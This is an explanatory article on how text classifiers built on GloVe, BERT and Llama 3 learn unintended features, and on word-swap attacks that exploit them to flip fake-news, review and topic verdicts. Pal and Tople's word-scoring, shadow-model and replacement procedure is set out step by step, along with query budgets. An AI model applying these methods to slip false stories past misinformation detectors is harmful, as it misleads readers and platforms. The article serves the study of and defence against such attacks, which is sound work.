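# How unintended features let text classifiers be steered into misclassification

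## How a text classifier comes to rely on features nobody intended

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, shops use them to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and researchers have built many that label news articles "real" or "fake". Instead of writing the sorting rules by hand, developers collect examples and mark each with its correct category, called a label. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the categories it assigns to those examples mostly match the labels.

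Training optimises only a classifier's agreement with the labels. If the real articles in a collection happen to be longer than the fake ones, a classifier can do well by measuring length, and it will continue to do well on new articles from the same sources. Length is then an unintended feature, which is a property of the input that the classifier uses although it does not bear on the task. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (Pal and Tople, 2020) brought the term into the study of classifiers built on public language models; other papers use the terms shortcuts or spurious features. Such features are a security problem as well as a scientific one, because a writer can often change them at will. If a classifier relies on length, someone may be able to pass off a false story as real by making it longer.

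### Teacher and student models

Most developers build a text classifier on top of a public model that someone else has trained on a very large body of text. The public model is called the teacher model, and the classifier built on it for a particular task is called the student model. The teacher turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, that the student can do arithmetic on. This vector is called the text's representation, or embedding.

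Teacher models differ in what they represent. GloVe, short for Global Vectors, gives each word one fixed vector, and words with similar meanings have similar vectors. "Bank" therefore has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The student model receives a sequence of these vectors and needs its own layers to combine them, often an LSTM, a network that processes the sequence word by word and keeps a running summary. BERT, a model from Google, computes each word's vector from the words on both sides of it, so "bank" has a different vector in each of the two sentences. Developers then condense BERT's word vectors into a single vector for the whole passage, which has 768 numbers in the base version. Because that vector already includes context, one simple layer on top is often enough.

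The developer also chooses how much of the teacher to retrain while training the student. If the teacher is frozen, its weights stay fixed and only the new layers change, so anyone can compute the student's internal representation exactly from the public model. Fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights too, usually in small steps, and the student's representations drift away from the public ones. Some developers freeze the early layers and retrain the later ones.

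### From a representation to a verdict

Write f(x) for the representation of a text x. The simplest student multiplies each number in f(x) by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

score = w·f(x) + b = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + b

A positive score means one class, say "real", and any other score means "fake". Texts that score exactly zero lie on the decision boundary.

Suppose the representation holds just two numbers. The first measures content, meaning how strongly the substance of the article supports the verdict "real", and the second measures length. Suppose also that training has produced the weights w = (1, 2) and the bias b = −1.2, so length counts twice as much as content.

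| Article | Content | Length | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True article, full length | 0.4 | 1.0 | +1.2 | real |
| Same article, cut to a third | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.13 | fake |
| False story, short | −0.4 | 0.3 | −1.0 | fake |
| Same story, padded | −0.4 | 1.0 | +0.4 | real |

In both pairs, the verdict flips even though the content column stays the same. In general, an edit that changes the representation by Δf changes the score by w·Δf. Shortening the true article changes its score by 2 × (−0.67), or about −1.33, which is slightly more than its 1.2 distance from the boundary. The verdict flips when the length falls below 0.4.

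This example simplifies two things. First, in a real BERT vector, a property like length is spread over many coordinates rather than having one to itself. It corresponds to a direction in the space, and its influence depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with that direction. Second, deleting two thirds of a real article usually removes some of its substance, so an experiment on length has to show that the true label has not changed.

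### Where the features come from

An unintended feature can come from the teacher or from the student's training data, and usually both contribute. The teacher's training had nothing to do with fake news or film reviews, so its representations contain much that is irrelevant to either. The student's data then determine which of these properties help to predict the label. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a feature's influence on a model's decisions can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and from the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data.

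Bias in the data is the easier of the two to see. Guo, Han and Huang (2021), in *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?*, trained a BERT classifier to sort Chinese news documents into politics, sport, education and computing. It reached 98.92% accuracy on test documents, but inserting the word "team" into a sentence about education changed its classification to "sport". Many of the sport documents came from academic reports, and "team" was frequent in them and less common in the other classes. The same was true of a stock phrase of the form "based on … this article", which the model classified as "sport" even on its own. These few hand-picked sentences don't establish a failure rate, but they show that a classifier can score almost perfectly on a test while using a rule that a human editor would reject.

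Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the general pattern its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement correctly, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer went with shape. There was no way to tell from the training set that shape was the intended feature. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital a scan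 came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the picture, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia.

A year earlier Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had given a formal account of why training does not filter such features out. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary has made the most damaging change to each input that the rules of the game permit. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Now take the simplest loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

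loss = − average of y·(w·f(x) + b)

Each feature contributes to this formula only through its weight times its correlation with the label. The formula has no term for robustness, so ordinary training does not favour robust features over brittle ones.

One experiment tested whether brittle features carry real information. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each photograph imperceptibly until a trained model assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the photograph with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a fresh model trained on it still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, a fixed rule set the new label for each class, so everything visible in the pictures pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

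Researchers still dispute how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural ones are, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", altered inputs that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had themselves allowed for other causes. The dispute matters less for text, because anyone can count words or stock phrases in a training set and check whether they correlate with the label.

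A feature can be unintended and still be predictive. If fake articles really are shorter, or really do use certain words more often, a classifier should use those differences on data from the same sources, provided accuracy is the only aim. But the writer chooses the words, as Pal and Tople point out, and the correlation holds only until writers have a reason to choose different ones.

### What makes a feature exploitable

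A correlation in a dataset does not by itself give a writer any hold on the classifier. Three conditions have to be met:

- The representation carries the feature, so that texts which differ in it receive different vectors.
- The classifier gives the feature weight.
- A writer can change the feature without changing the true label.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that models sometimes favour an easy feature over a harder one that predicts the label better, and that the features they do not use often remain partly readable in their representations. So a researcher who can read a text's length off its BERT vector has shown that the vector contains that information, but not that a given classifier uses it.

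Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, rely on surface cues that correlate with labels in the training data. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They selected ten cues that each went with one of these labels, such as a negation in the second sentence. For each cue, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the cue without changing the relation between the sentences, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa six. One cue raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data but had no such effect on either model. The rewriting is imperfect, since removing one cue can disturb other properties of the sentence, and the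 method sometimes removes several cues together. Still, counting correlations would have overstated what both classifiers relied on and missed the difference between them.

A writer can use a feature to cause a misclassification only if they can change it without changing the correct label. The word "terrible" in a film review is present in the representation and surely carries weight, but replacing it with "wonderful" changes the reviewer's opinion, so the classifier should change its label. A writer can, however, change an article's length, a publisher's habitual phrasing or the mention of a team without changing the facts of the article.

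### Failing on new data and being steered

Unintended features lead to two kinds of failure, which people often confuse. The first comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use, which can arise without anyone intending it. For example, if a classifier treats short length as a sign that an article is fake, it will start labeling true articles as fake when its input comes to include a news agency that publishes short, accurate bulletins. The second is steering, in which a person picks a particular text and alters it until the classifier gives the label they want.

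To study distribution shift, researchers compare a classifier's results on two sets of texts. To study steering, they compare its predictions on the same text before and after an edit, and have to check that the edit left the true label unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues connect the two by treating an adversarial attack as a test on the worst-case shifted data for one particular model. However, failure under one does not imply failure under the other. A classifier may fail on next year's news because of a change that no single writer could bring about, and Guo and colleagues' classifier, which scored 98.92%, showed no problem until somebody edited a sentence.

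*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of the first kind. Its classifier is a single linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, which makes it almost exactly the classifier of the formula above, with 768 features instead of two. One task was to predict whether readers had found an Amazon book review helpful. The researchers planted a marker word that agreed with the label in 70% of the reviews in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, and added some noise to the labels so that the genuine signal would not dominate. Accuracy was 81% on reviews with the same pattern but 12% on reviews where the marker always disagreed with the label. Guessing at random would give 50%, so the classifier was clearly relying on the marker. A training method that penalises features whose link with the label varies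 between parts of the training data raised the 12% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on reviews with the original pattern by nearly six percentage points. The method works only if the developer can divide the training data into parts where the strength of that link differs.

In a second test, the researchers inserted actors' names into some of the film reviews used for training, with Morgan Freeman mostly in favourable ones and Adam Sandler mostly in unfavourable ones. Accuracy was 76% on unmodified test reviews and 57% when each review contained the misleading name. The researchers designed this as a study of distribution shift, without an attacker, but it is close to steering because any reviewer can mention an actor.

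Most studies report such results as accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy overstates a classifier's performance when one class is rare. If 100 of 1,000 articles are fake, a program that labels every article real is 90% accurate but finds none of the fakes. The F1 score guards against this by combining precision and recall for the class of interest. Here, precision is the share of articles flagged as fake that are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.

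F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that finds 60 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags 20 real articles has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67, although its accuracy is 94%. The program that calls everything real finds no fakes, so its F1 is 0. When there are several classes, authors often average the F1 across them. Attack accuracy is the share of altered inputs that end up in the class the attacker wants, so a high figure is bad for the classifier's owner.

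### The grey-box setting

How much an attacker can do depends on how much of the model they can inspect. In a white-box setting they have the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box setting they can only submit texts and see the output. A student model built on a public teacher falls in between, in what is called a grey-box setting. The attacker can download the teacher and compute the representation of any text, as often as they like and without anyone noticing, but they can only query the student, and those queries may be charged for or limited in number.

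An attacker who knows the public part of a classifier can sometimes recover the rest by querying it. Suppose a website returns the probability p that an article x is real, using a single linear layer on a frozen BERT. With the standard output function, log(p / (1 − p)) equals w·f(x) + b, where f(x) is BERT's output and w and b are the layer's weights and constant. The attacker can compute f(x) from the public model, so each query gives one linear equation in w and b. There are 768 weights and one constant, so 769 sufficiently varied queries recover the layer, up to rounding in the published probabilities. The attacker can then test edits without querying the website. This exact calculation no longer works if BERT has been fine-tuned, because f(x) is no longer the public model's output.

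The expense of training good teachers also helps the attacker. Because a few teachers underlie a great many students, an attacker who learns what one teacher encodes can use that knowledge against every classifier built on it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this for images in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. Their attack starts from a source photograph and a target photograph, say of two different people. It computes the target's representation at a chosen layer of the public teacher, then adjusts the source's pixels to bring its representation as close to the target's as a limit on visible distortion allows. The layers above receive only that representation, so if the match were perfect, the student would have to give both pictures the same label, however it had been trained.

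Across 1,000 random pairs of photographs, the student models classified 92.6% of the altered faces and 95.9% of the altered irises as the target class. Both students had every layer frozen except the last. The figure was 43.7% for a traffic-sign classifier with ten of sixteen layers frozen, and 1.1% for a flower classifier with a fully fine-tuned teacher. Each training method was used on a different task, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the task. The traffic-sign task provides better evidence, because the attack on it worked best when aimed at the tenth layer, the last frozen one, and less well at the layers on either side.

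The attacker can work out which teacher a student was built on without being told. Wang and colleagues made images that drive one particular teacher's final representation to zero, so that a student built on it returns little more than its constant term, a recognisably flat output. With a few such images per candidate teacher, they identified the right one for all seven frozen students they tried.

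Many developers do not have enough data to use fine-tuning as a defence. With 50 training photographs per person, the face classifier reached 97.69% accuracy when only its last layer was trainable, but 19.1% when the developers unfroze two more. Even after retraining on new data, the feature-extracting part of a student stays close to the teacher's, according to *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey. It was evidently not close enough for the attack on the flower classifier, which had to copy a representation under a tight limit on distortion and so had little room for error. An attack that only needs the student to keep responding to length, or to a certain word, can tolerate much more drift.

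An attacker can change an image's pixels by amounts that nobody notices, but can only replace a word or leave it alone. Attacks on text therefore rely on changes that readers can see but have no reason to mind, such as a synonym, a missing paragraph or an extra sentence.

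## Swapping words in movie reviews and news articles

The simplest such edit replaces a word with one of similar meaning. Pal and Tople used it to attack classifiers built on GloVe. They assume the grey-box setting and have in mind a website or browser plug-in that judges whether news is fake. The attacker sees the probability of each class for every text submitted.

They trained students on three collections. The first contains news articles labelled real or fake, with 5,335 for training and 1,000 for testing. The second, IMDB, contains 50,000 favourable and unfavourable film reviews, half of them for testing. The third, 20 Newsgroups, contains posts from twenty online discussion groups, which also fall into six broader classes. Each student passed the GloVe vectors through one LSTM layer and then a linear layer. Before any attack, the fine-tuned students correctly classified 95.4% of the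 test news articles and 90.3% of the reviews. For the posts, they classified 92.1% correctly with six classes and 67.3% with twenty.

### Scoring words one at a time

The attack assumes that each word pushes the verdict towards one class by a fixed amount, wherever it stands in the text. To measure the push, the attacker submits the word on its own, as if it were a complete article, and reads off the two probabilities. The word's score K for the likelier class is the gap between them, and its score for the other class is zero:

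K(word, A) = p(A) − p(B) if p(A) is larger, otherwise 0

A text's score for a class is the sum over its words:

K(text, A) = K(word₁, A) + K(word₂, A) + … + K(wordₙ, A)

These sums need a correction. If most of the vocabulary leans towards "fake", even a neutral article collects a large fake total. Pal and Tople therefore divide each total by t, the share of the vocabulary that leans towards that class:

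predicted class = the class j with the largest K(text, j) / t(j)

In their fine-tuned news classifier, fake-leaning words outnumbered real-leaning ones by 1.1 to 1, so t is about 0.524 for fake and 0.476 for real. Take a text of just five words, with made-up probabilities:

| Word | p(fake) | p(real) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikileaks | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 for fake |
| sources | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 for fake |
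| claimed | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 for fake |
| Obama | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 for real |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 for real |

The fake scores add up to 1.60 and the real ones to 1.30. Dividing by t gives corrected totals of 3.05 and 2.73, so the prediction is "fake". If "officials" scores 0.20 for real, replacing "sources" with "officials" changes the corrected totals to 2.10 for fake and 3.15 for real, and the prediction changes to "real".

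The sum ignores word order, so it could easily have predicted an LSTM's output poorly. Pal and Tople checked it on 2,000 real and 2,000 fake articles. It gave the true label for 97.4% of them with word scores from the fine-tuned student, and for 85.8% with scores from a student whose GloVe layer stayed frozen. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the test set held only 1,000 articles, so at least 3,000 of the 4,000 must have come from the training data unless there was another source. They also measure agreement with the true labels, whereas an attacker needs the sum to match the student's output. In a smaller demonstration of that match, Pal and Tople replaced the fake-leaning words in one fake article with real-leaning ones, and the student's output moved in step with the word scores until the classification changed.

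With n classes, a word's score for its likeliest class is that class's probability minus the average of the rest:

K(word, o) = p(o) − (sum of the other probabilities) / (n − 1)

A word with probability 0.5 for politics and 0.1 for each of five other classes would score 0.4 for politics. Many tiny scores from common words can outweigh a few large ones, so Pal and Tople ignore scores below a threshold. With six classes, they correctly classified at least 88 of 100 posts from each class they list by summing the remaining scores. Finer classes were harder to recognise, and the method correctly classified 96 of 100 baseball posts but only 52 of 100 about gun politics.

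### Predicting the scores of unqueried words

The news classifier's vocabulary has 43,348 words, too many to submit one by one to a site that counts queries. But a small number of common words make up most of any text, so the attacker queries 1,000 common words and uses the answers to train their own "shadow model". This model predicts a word's score from its GloVe vector. The attacker then has exact scores for the words they queried and estimates for the rest.

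The estimate should be good if the student still uses the public vectors. Two words that lie close together in GloVe are then nearly the same input to the student and should have similar scores. Fine-tuning moves the student's copies of the vectors, and the attacker cannot see where they went. Pal and Tople tested this with three news classifiers, one of which started from random vectors instead of GloVe. They measured the shadow model's accuracy on words it had not trained on:

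| Student's word vectors | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, frozen | 67.1% | 78.2% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| GloVe, fine-tuned | 59.9% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| Random start | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 56.6% |

This is the only controlled evidence in the paper that sharing a teacher helps the attacker. Each row uses the same task and number of queries, and only the origin and treatment of the vectors differ. Without a shared teacher, the attacker learned almost nothing about the other 42,000 words from 1,000 queries, since guessing between two classes would give about 50%. With a frozen shared teacher, the attacker learned most of what there was to know from the same number of queries. Fine-tuning removed most of that advantage.

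However, the table is about predicting scores. Pal and Tople did not attack the student that had random vectors, so the paper does not show how many more articles an attacker can flip because the victim used GloVe.

### Choosing the replacements

With scores in hand, the attacker edits a text as follows:

1. Rank the words by their score for the text's present class, highest first.
2. For the top word, list its nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors. Pal and Tople used 10 or 20 for reviews and news.
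3. Keep only neighbours that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs and that match the original's part of speech.
4. Insert the neighbour with the highest score for the target class, unless the original already scores higher for that class.
5. Continue down the ranking until 20% of the words are new or no candidates remain.

None of these steps queries the student. The attacker makes the 1,000 queries once and can then alter any number of texts, at about seven seconds each. But an attacker who never looks at the student's output cannot tell when the classification has changed, and the published procedure has no rule for stopping early. It therefore keeps changing words up to the limit, even when two or three swaps would have been enough.

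### Results on reviews and news

Pal and Tople tried to flip 1,000 texts in each direction, with these attack accuracies:

| Direction | 10 neighbours | 20 neighbours | 20 neighbours, student trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to unfavourable review | 85.8% | 94.2% | 95.9% |
| Unfavourable to favourable review | 82.8% | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Real to fake news | 83.5% | 89.3% | 75.7% |
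| Fake to real news | 56.2% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

The student models here were fine-tuned. Pal and Tople sampled the reviews at random and don't mention removing those the student already misclassified, which would be about one in ten. Some of the successes may therefore be ordinary errors, which could account for a few percentage points but not for success rates above 90%.

Real news was easier to push towards "fake" than the other way round. Pal and Tople attribute this to the news classifier having more fake-leaning words than real-leaning ones, with a higher total score, so a word in a true article was more likely to have a suitable neighbour. But word counts can't fully explain the difference, because the ratio of the two kinds of word in the frozen student was 0.99, and the attack still flipped 75.3% of real articles against 54.1% of fake ones. With dropout, the difference reversed slightly.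 The difference seems to be a property of particular trained classifiers, not of fake news in general.

The attack was less successful against frozen students in both directions, even though the shadow model predicted their scores much better. At 20 neighbours and a 20% limit, fine-tuning the GloVe layer raised attack accuracy from 75.3% to 89.3% for real articles and from 54.1% to 70.5% for fake ones. Poor estimates had a limited effect mainly because the attacker had queried the common words directly and needed the shadow model only for rarer ones. Fine-tuning probably also gives single words more influence on the classification, because training can move each word's vector towards the class it appears in most often. The earlier check on the scores is consistent with this, since their sums recovered the label far more often for the fine-tuned student than for the frozen one.

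The 20% limit on word changes considerably weakened the attack on news. When Pal and Tople allowed half of the words to change, attack accuracy against the fine-tuned student rose to 96.2% for real articles and 90.3% for fake ones. Removing the limit added at most a percentage point, because few of the remaining words had an admissible neighbour.

### More classes, more distant neighbours

The newsgroup posts needed much looser rules. Pal and Tople took 100 posts on politics and tried to move them into each of the five other broad classes. With 300 neighbours per word, the average attack accuracy was 75%. The average hides an enormous spread:

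| Target class | 100 neighbours | 300 neighbours | Average share of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreation | 99% | 100% | 37% |
| Science | 68% | 97% | 31% |
| Religion | 51% | 93% | 26% |
| Miscellaneous | 36% | 80% | 31% |
| Computers | 0% | 3% | 9% |

Political words have few neighbours that the classifier associates with computers, so the attacker soon ran out of candidates. For every other target class, the edits far exceeded the 20% limit for reviews and news.

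With all twenty classes, Pal and Tople tried to move posts from a general politics group to each of the other nineteen. Using 200 neighbours, they succeeded 41% of the time on average. The success rate was 100% for the group on Middle Eastern politics, 94% for baseball and 84% for gun politics, but zero for motorcycles and three of the five computer groups. The edits changed at most 6% of the words. More classes divide the vocabulary more finely, so fewer words have a neighbour with a useful score for any one target.

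The six-class results are weak evidence of misclassification in the strict sense. A word's three-hundredth nearest neighbour is rarely a synonym, and a post's nouns and verbs determine its topic. If an attacker replaces over a third of the words in a political post with words typical of sports and hobbies, a human reader might well classify it as recreation too.

### Whether the edited texts keep their meaning

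A similar doubt applies to the reviews and news articles. Pal and Tople write that choosing close GloVe neighbours "guarantees semantic correctness", but it doesn't, because GloVe learns a word's vector from the words that appear around it, and opposites appear in much the same surroundings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", and "west" as the nearest neighbour of "east". Matching the part of speech doesn't prevent such swaps, since "expensive" and "cheaper" are both adjectives.

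Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the finished vectors using lists of known synonyms and opposites. It minimises the sum of three penalties, which apply when opposites are too close, when synonyms are not close enough, and when a word moves away from its original neighbours. After the adjustment, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop and had been public for four years when Pal and Tople published their paper, but they used the ordinary vectors.

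In one of the printed examples, the attack changed a review's "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "unspeakable directing, unspeakable assassination". The student went from 99% confident that the review was unfavourable to 90% confident that it was favourable. The altered review is still plainly hostile, but its wording is unnatural. In another example, the complaint that the laughs are "few" became a statement that they are "several", and a "plotless" comedy became a "balanchine" one. A third reads better, with "terrible" changed to "horrible", "script" to "screenplay" and "weak" to "sluggish".

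Pal and Tople did not have people read the altered texts. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues had done so for a similar attack on IMDB reviews in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their attack chose replacement words using counter-fitted vectors and a language model that removed words unsuited to the context. It turned the same "terrible" review into one with "horrific acting, horrific plot". They showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared the altered reviews with the originals, rating them 2.23 on average on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Word swaps can therefore fool an LSTM and leave readers' judgement mostly intact, but one can't assume the 92.3% holds for an attack with looser rules about which words count as similar.

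A review classifier should use words like "terrible", but the attack exploits the very different scores the classifier gives to words that readers treat as equivalent. In an example from *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), two swaps made a classifier label a favourable review unfavourable. The classifier had not learned that "smashing" is praise, so replacing "great" with "smashing" cut its confidence that the review was favourable from 96.4% to 50.1%, almost exactly at the decision boundary. Replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" then cut it to 15.9%.

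Pal and Tople found that "Wikileaks" in a news article had a high score for fake news, and "Obama" a high score for real news. Neither name bears on whether an article is true, so both are unintended features. But names are awkward to use in a word-swapping attack, because replacing one can change the facts in the article. Pal and Tople's rule does not exclude them, and attacks of this type do replace them. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, compared three such attacks and found that all of them altered proper nouns, for instance replacing Melbourne with other Australian cities. One attack changed the day given for a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday.

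A true report becomes false if a word swap changes the city or president it names. If the classifier then labels it fake, it may be right, though not for a good reason. The 89.3% for real-to-fake news could include many such cases. The 70.5% for fake-to-real news is better evidence, because swapping a few words seldom makes a false story true. That direction also matters more to someone who wants to spread false stories.

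### Whether a shared teacher raises the risk

Pal and Tople conclude that transfer learning, or building a classifier on a public teacher, makes it more susceptible to attack. Apart from the shadow-model experiment, they base this on a comparison with five earlier attacks on IMDB classifiers that they say were not transfer learned. Their attack reached 96.7%, slightly below the 97% of Alzantot and colleagues and above the other four, which ranged from 67% to 94%.

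The comparison does not support the conclusion. The strongest rival attack, by Alzantot and colleagues, is in the wrong category, because the classifier they attacked also began by converting every word to a 300-number GloVe vector, as Pal and Tople's student models did. The next highest figure, 93.92%, comes from *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018), which presents a training method that improves accuracy by exposing a classifier to small shifts in its word vectors. The paper reports a test error of 6.08% on IMDB, or an accuracy of 93.92%. The number listed as an attack's success rate thus appears to be the share of ordinary reviews that a well-trained classifier got right.

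The remaining attacks targeted other kinds of network, mostly convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for short patterns of adjacent words. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) ran the same attacks on several architectures and found that LSTMs seemed more vulnerable than CNNs or a simple average of word vectors. A higher figure against an LSTM may therefore be due more to the LSTM than to the attack or the teacher. The comparison also leaves out TextFooler, the strongest attack of the time. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which flipped an LSTM's classification of 99.7% of reviews while changing only 5.1% of the words.

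One could test the claim by training the same LSTM twice on the same reviews, starting once from GloVe vectors and once from random ones, and attacking both versions. The test would also have to separate two uses of GloVe. The shadow model uses it to copy part of the victim model, which works only if the victim was built on GloVe. An attacker can also use GloVe to find synonyms as replacement words, whatever classifier is under attack. Alzantot and colleagues point out that the vectors they used to find synonyms were independent of those in the victim.

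The grey-box setting clearly requires fewer queries. Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered versions of a text, combines the most promising ones, swaps another word in each, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. It queries the victim model throughout and starts over with each new text. Pal and Tople's attacker makes 1,000 queries once, which averages half a query per review across the 2,000 reviews in their experiment.

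### Fine-tuning, dropout and adversarial training

One of the three defences Pal and Tople considered was fine-tuning the teacher. The fine-tuned students were easier to fool, although fine-tuning should help if the attack depends on the public vectors. Pal and Tople explain that their altered texts depend only on the student's use of certain words as important features, not on the GloVe vectors. This is plausible, but it undercuts their main thesis. If the attack works better once the student has moved away from the teacher, most of the weakness must come from the student's own training.

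Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, here half, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them. Pal and Tople report that it made the attack more successful. Attack accuracy did rise in three of the four directions, by less than two percentage points in both directions for reviews and by about eight for fake-to-real news. For real-to-fake news, it fell by almost fourteen points. Average attack accuracy on news therefore fell from 80% to 76.9%, making the classifier slightly harder to fool. Dropout discourages a network from memorising its training data, but a word associated with one label throughout the data is still useful for classification. Pal and Tople suggest that a higher dropout rate might stop the network from relying on single words but lower its accuracy. They did not test this.

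The third defence, adversarial training, adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Pal and Tople dismiss it without testing it, by analogy with an experiment by Alzantot and colleagues. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 altered reviews, added them to the training set and trained a new classifier from scratch. The new classifier labelled nearly all of those 1,000 correctly but was no harder to fool with newly altered reviews. Pal and Tople argue from this result that an attacker can always switch to other words.

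That experiment was preliminary, and the 1,000 texts made up only about 4% of the enlarged training set. The claim that adversarial training cannot work against word swaps was too strong, given later results. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* found that adversarial training improved robustness against its own word-replacement attack, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* reports a defence with consistently better accuracy than earlier ones on both clean and attacked texts. Neither paper tested the word-score attack, so nobody has shown that these methods would stop it.

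### Attacks on newer classifiers

BERT withstood Pal and Tople's attack, which they attributed to its use of context, but attacks that test each swap on the target classifier have succeeded against it. *Less is More* (2023) gives IMDB results for three of these. Depending on the attack, the accuracy of an undefended BERT classifier fell from 94.1% to between 3.5% and 36.2%, and that of an LSTM from 87.4% to between 0.9% and 8.2%. Singh and colleagues also found that BERT held up better than an LSTM, using shorter reviews of about 20 words. Their attack, another genetic algorithm, changed about a fifth of the words and reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 77.9% to 7.0% and BERT's from 84.2% to 19.5%. Some of its swaps are no better than Pal and Tople's: "figures from the real-life story" became "numerals", and "dramatic" became "whopping".

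Using a larger language model does not prevent these attacks. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) attacked six classifiers, including one built on Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. Their method deletes parts of a text to find the word that most affects the classification. It then tries that word's synonyms from WordNet, a hand-made dictionary of word relations, and moves on to the next word if none of them changes the classification. On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of the reviews that the Llama 3 classifier had got right, depending on the search strategy, and changed between 7% and 11% of the words. DeBERTa, a refinement of BERT's design, was more resistant on IMDB, where the attack succeeded about 70% of the time, but on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops the success rate was at least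 95%. As in Pal and Tople's study, no human readers checked the results.

News topics were harder to flip than opinions. On AG News, which sorts short news items into four topics, the success rate against Llama 3 was 66% to 69%, and the attack had to change around 30% of the words. Singh and colleagues' attack lowered BERT's accuracy on the same data only from 95.1% to 73.2%. This is probably because a short review's sentiment depends on two or three opinion words, while almost every noun in a news item points to its topic. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* had reported the same gap between AG News and IMDB and attributed it to the much greater length of IMDB reviews, which offer more words to change. Length seems not to explain Singh and colleagues' results, because their film reviews were half as long as the news items and still far easier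 to flip.

All of these attacks need many queries for each text. Against Llama 3, Belde and colleagues used between 415 and 581 queries per successful IMDB review, more than most websites would allow from one user. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, set a limit of 50 queries per text, because estimates of how many posts social media sites accept from a user in a day range from 10 to 100. They tested BERT-ATTACK, a word-swapping method, against BERT classifiers for several kinds of misinformation. It flipped 35% of single sentences labelled for propaganda, which averaged 24 words, but none of the 400 partisan news articles, which averaged 709 words. BERT-ATTACK first deletes each word in turn to see which matter most, so on the articles it used up its 50 queries before replacing any words.

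The limit also showed how rough the swaps were. Two linguists compared the altered texts with texts reworded using a language model's suggestions. When they had a preference, they judged the word-swapping methods better at keeping the meaning in only 25% to 36% of cases, depending on the task. In a sentence about the Guardian, one swap had replaced the newspaper's name with "forward".

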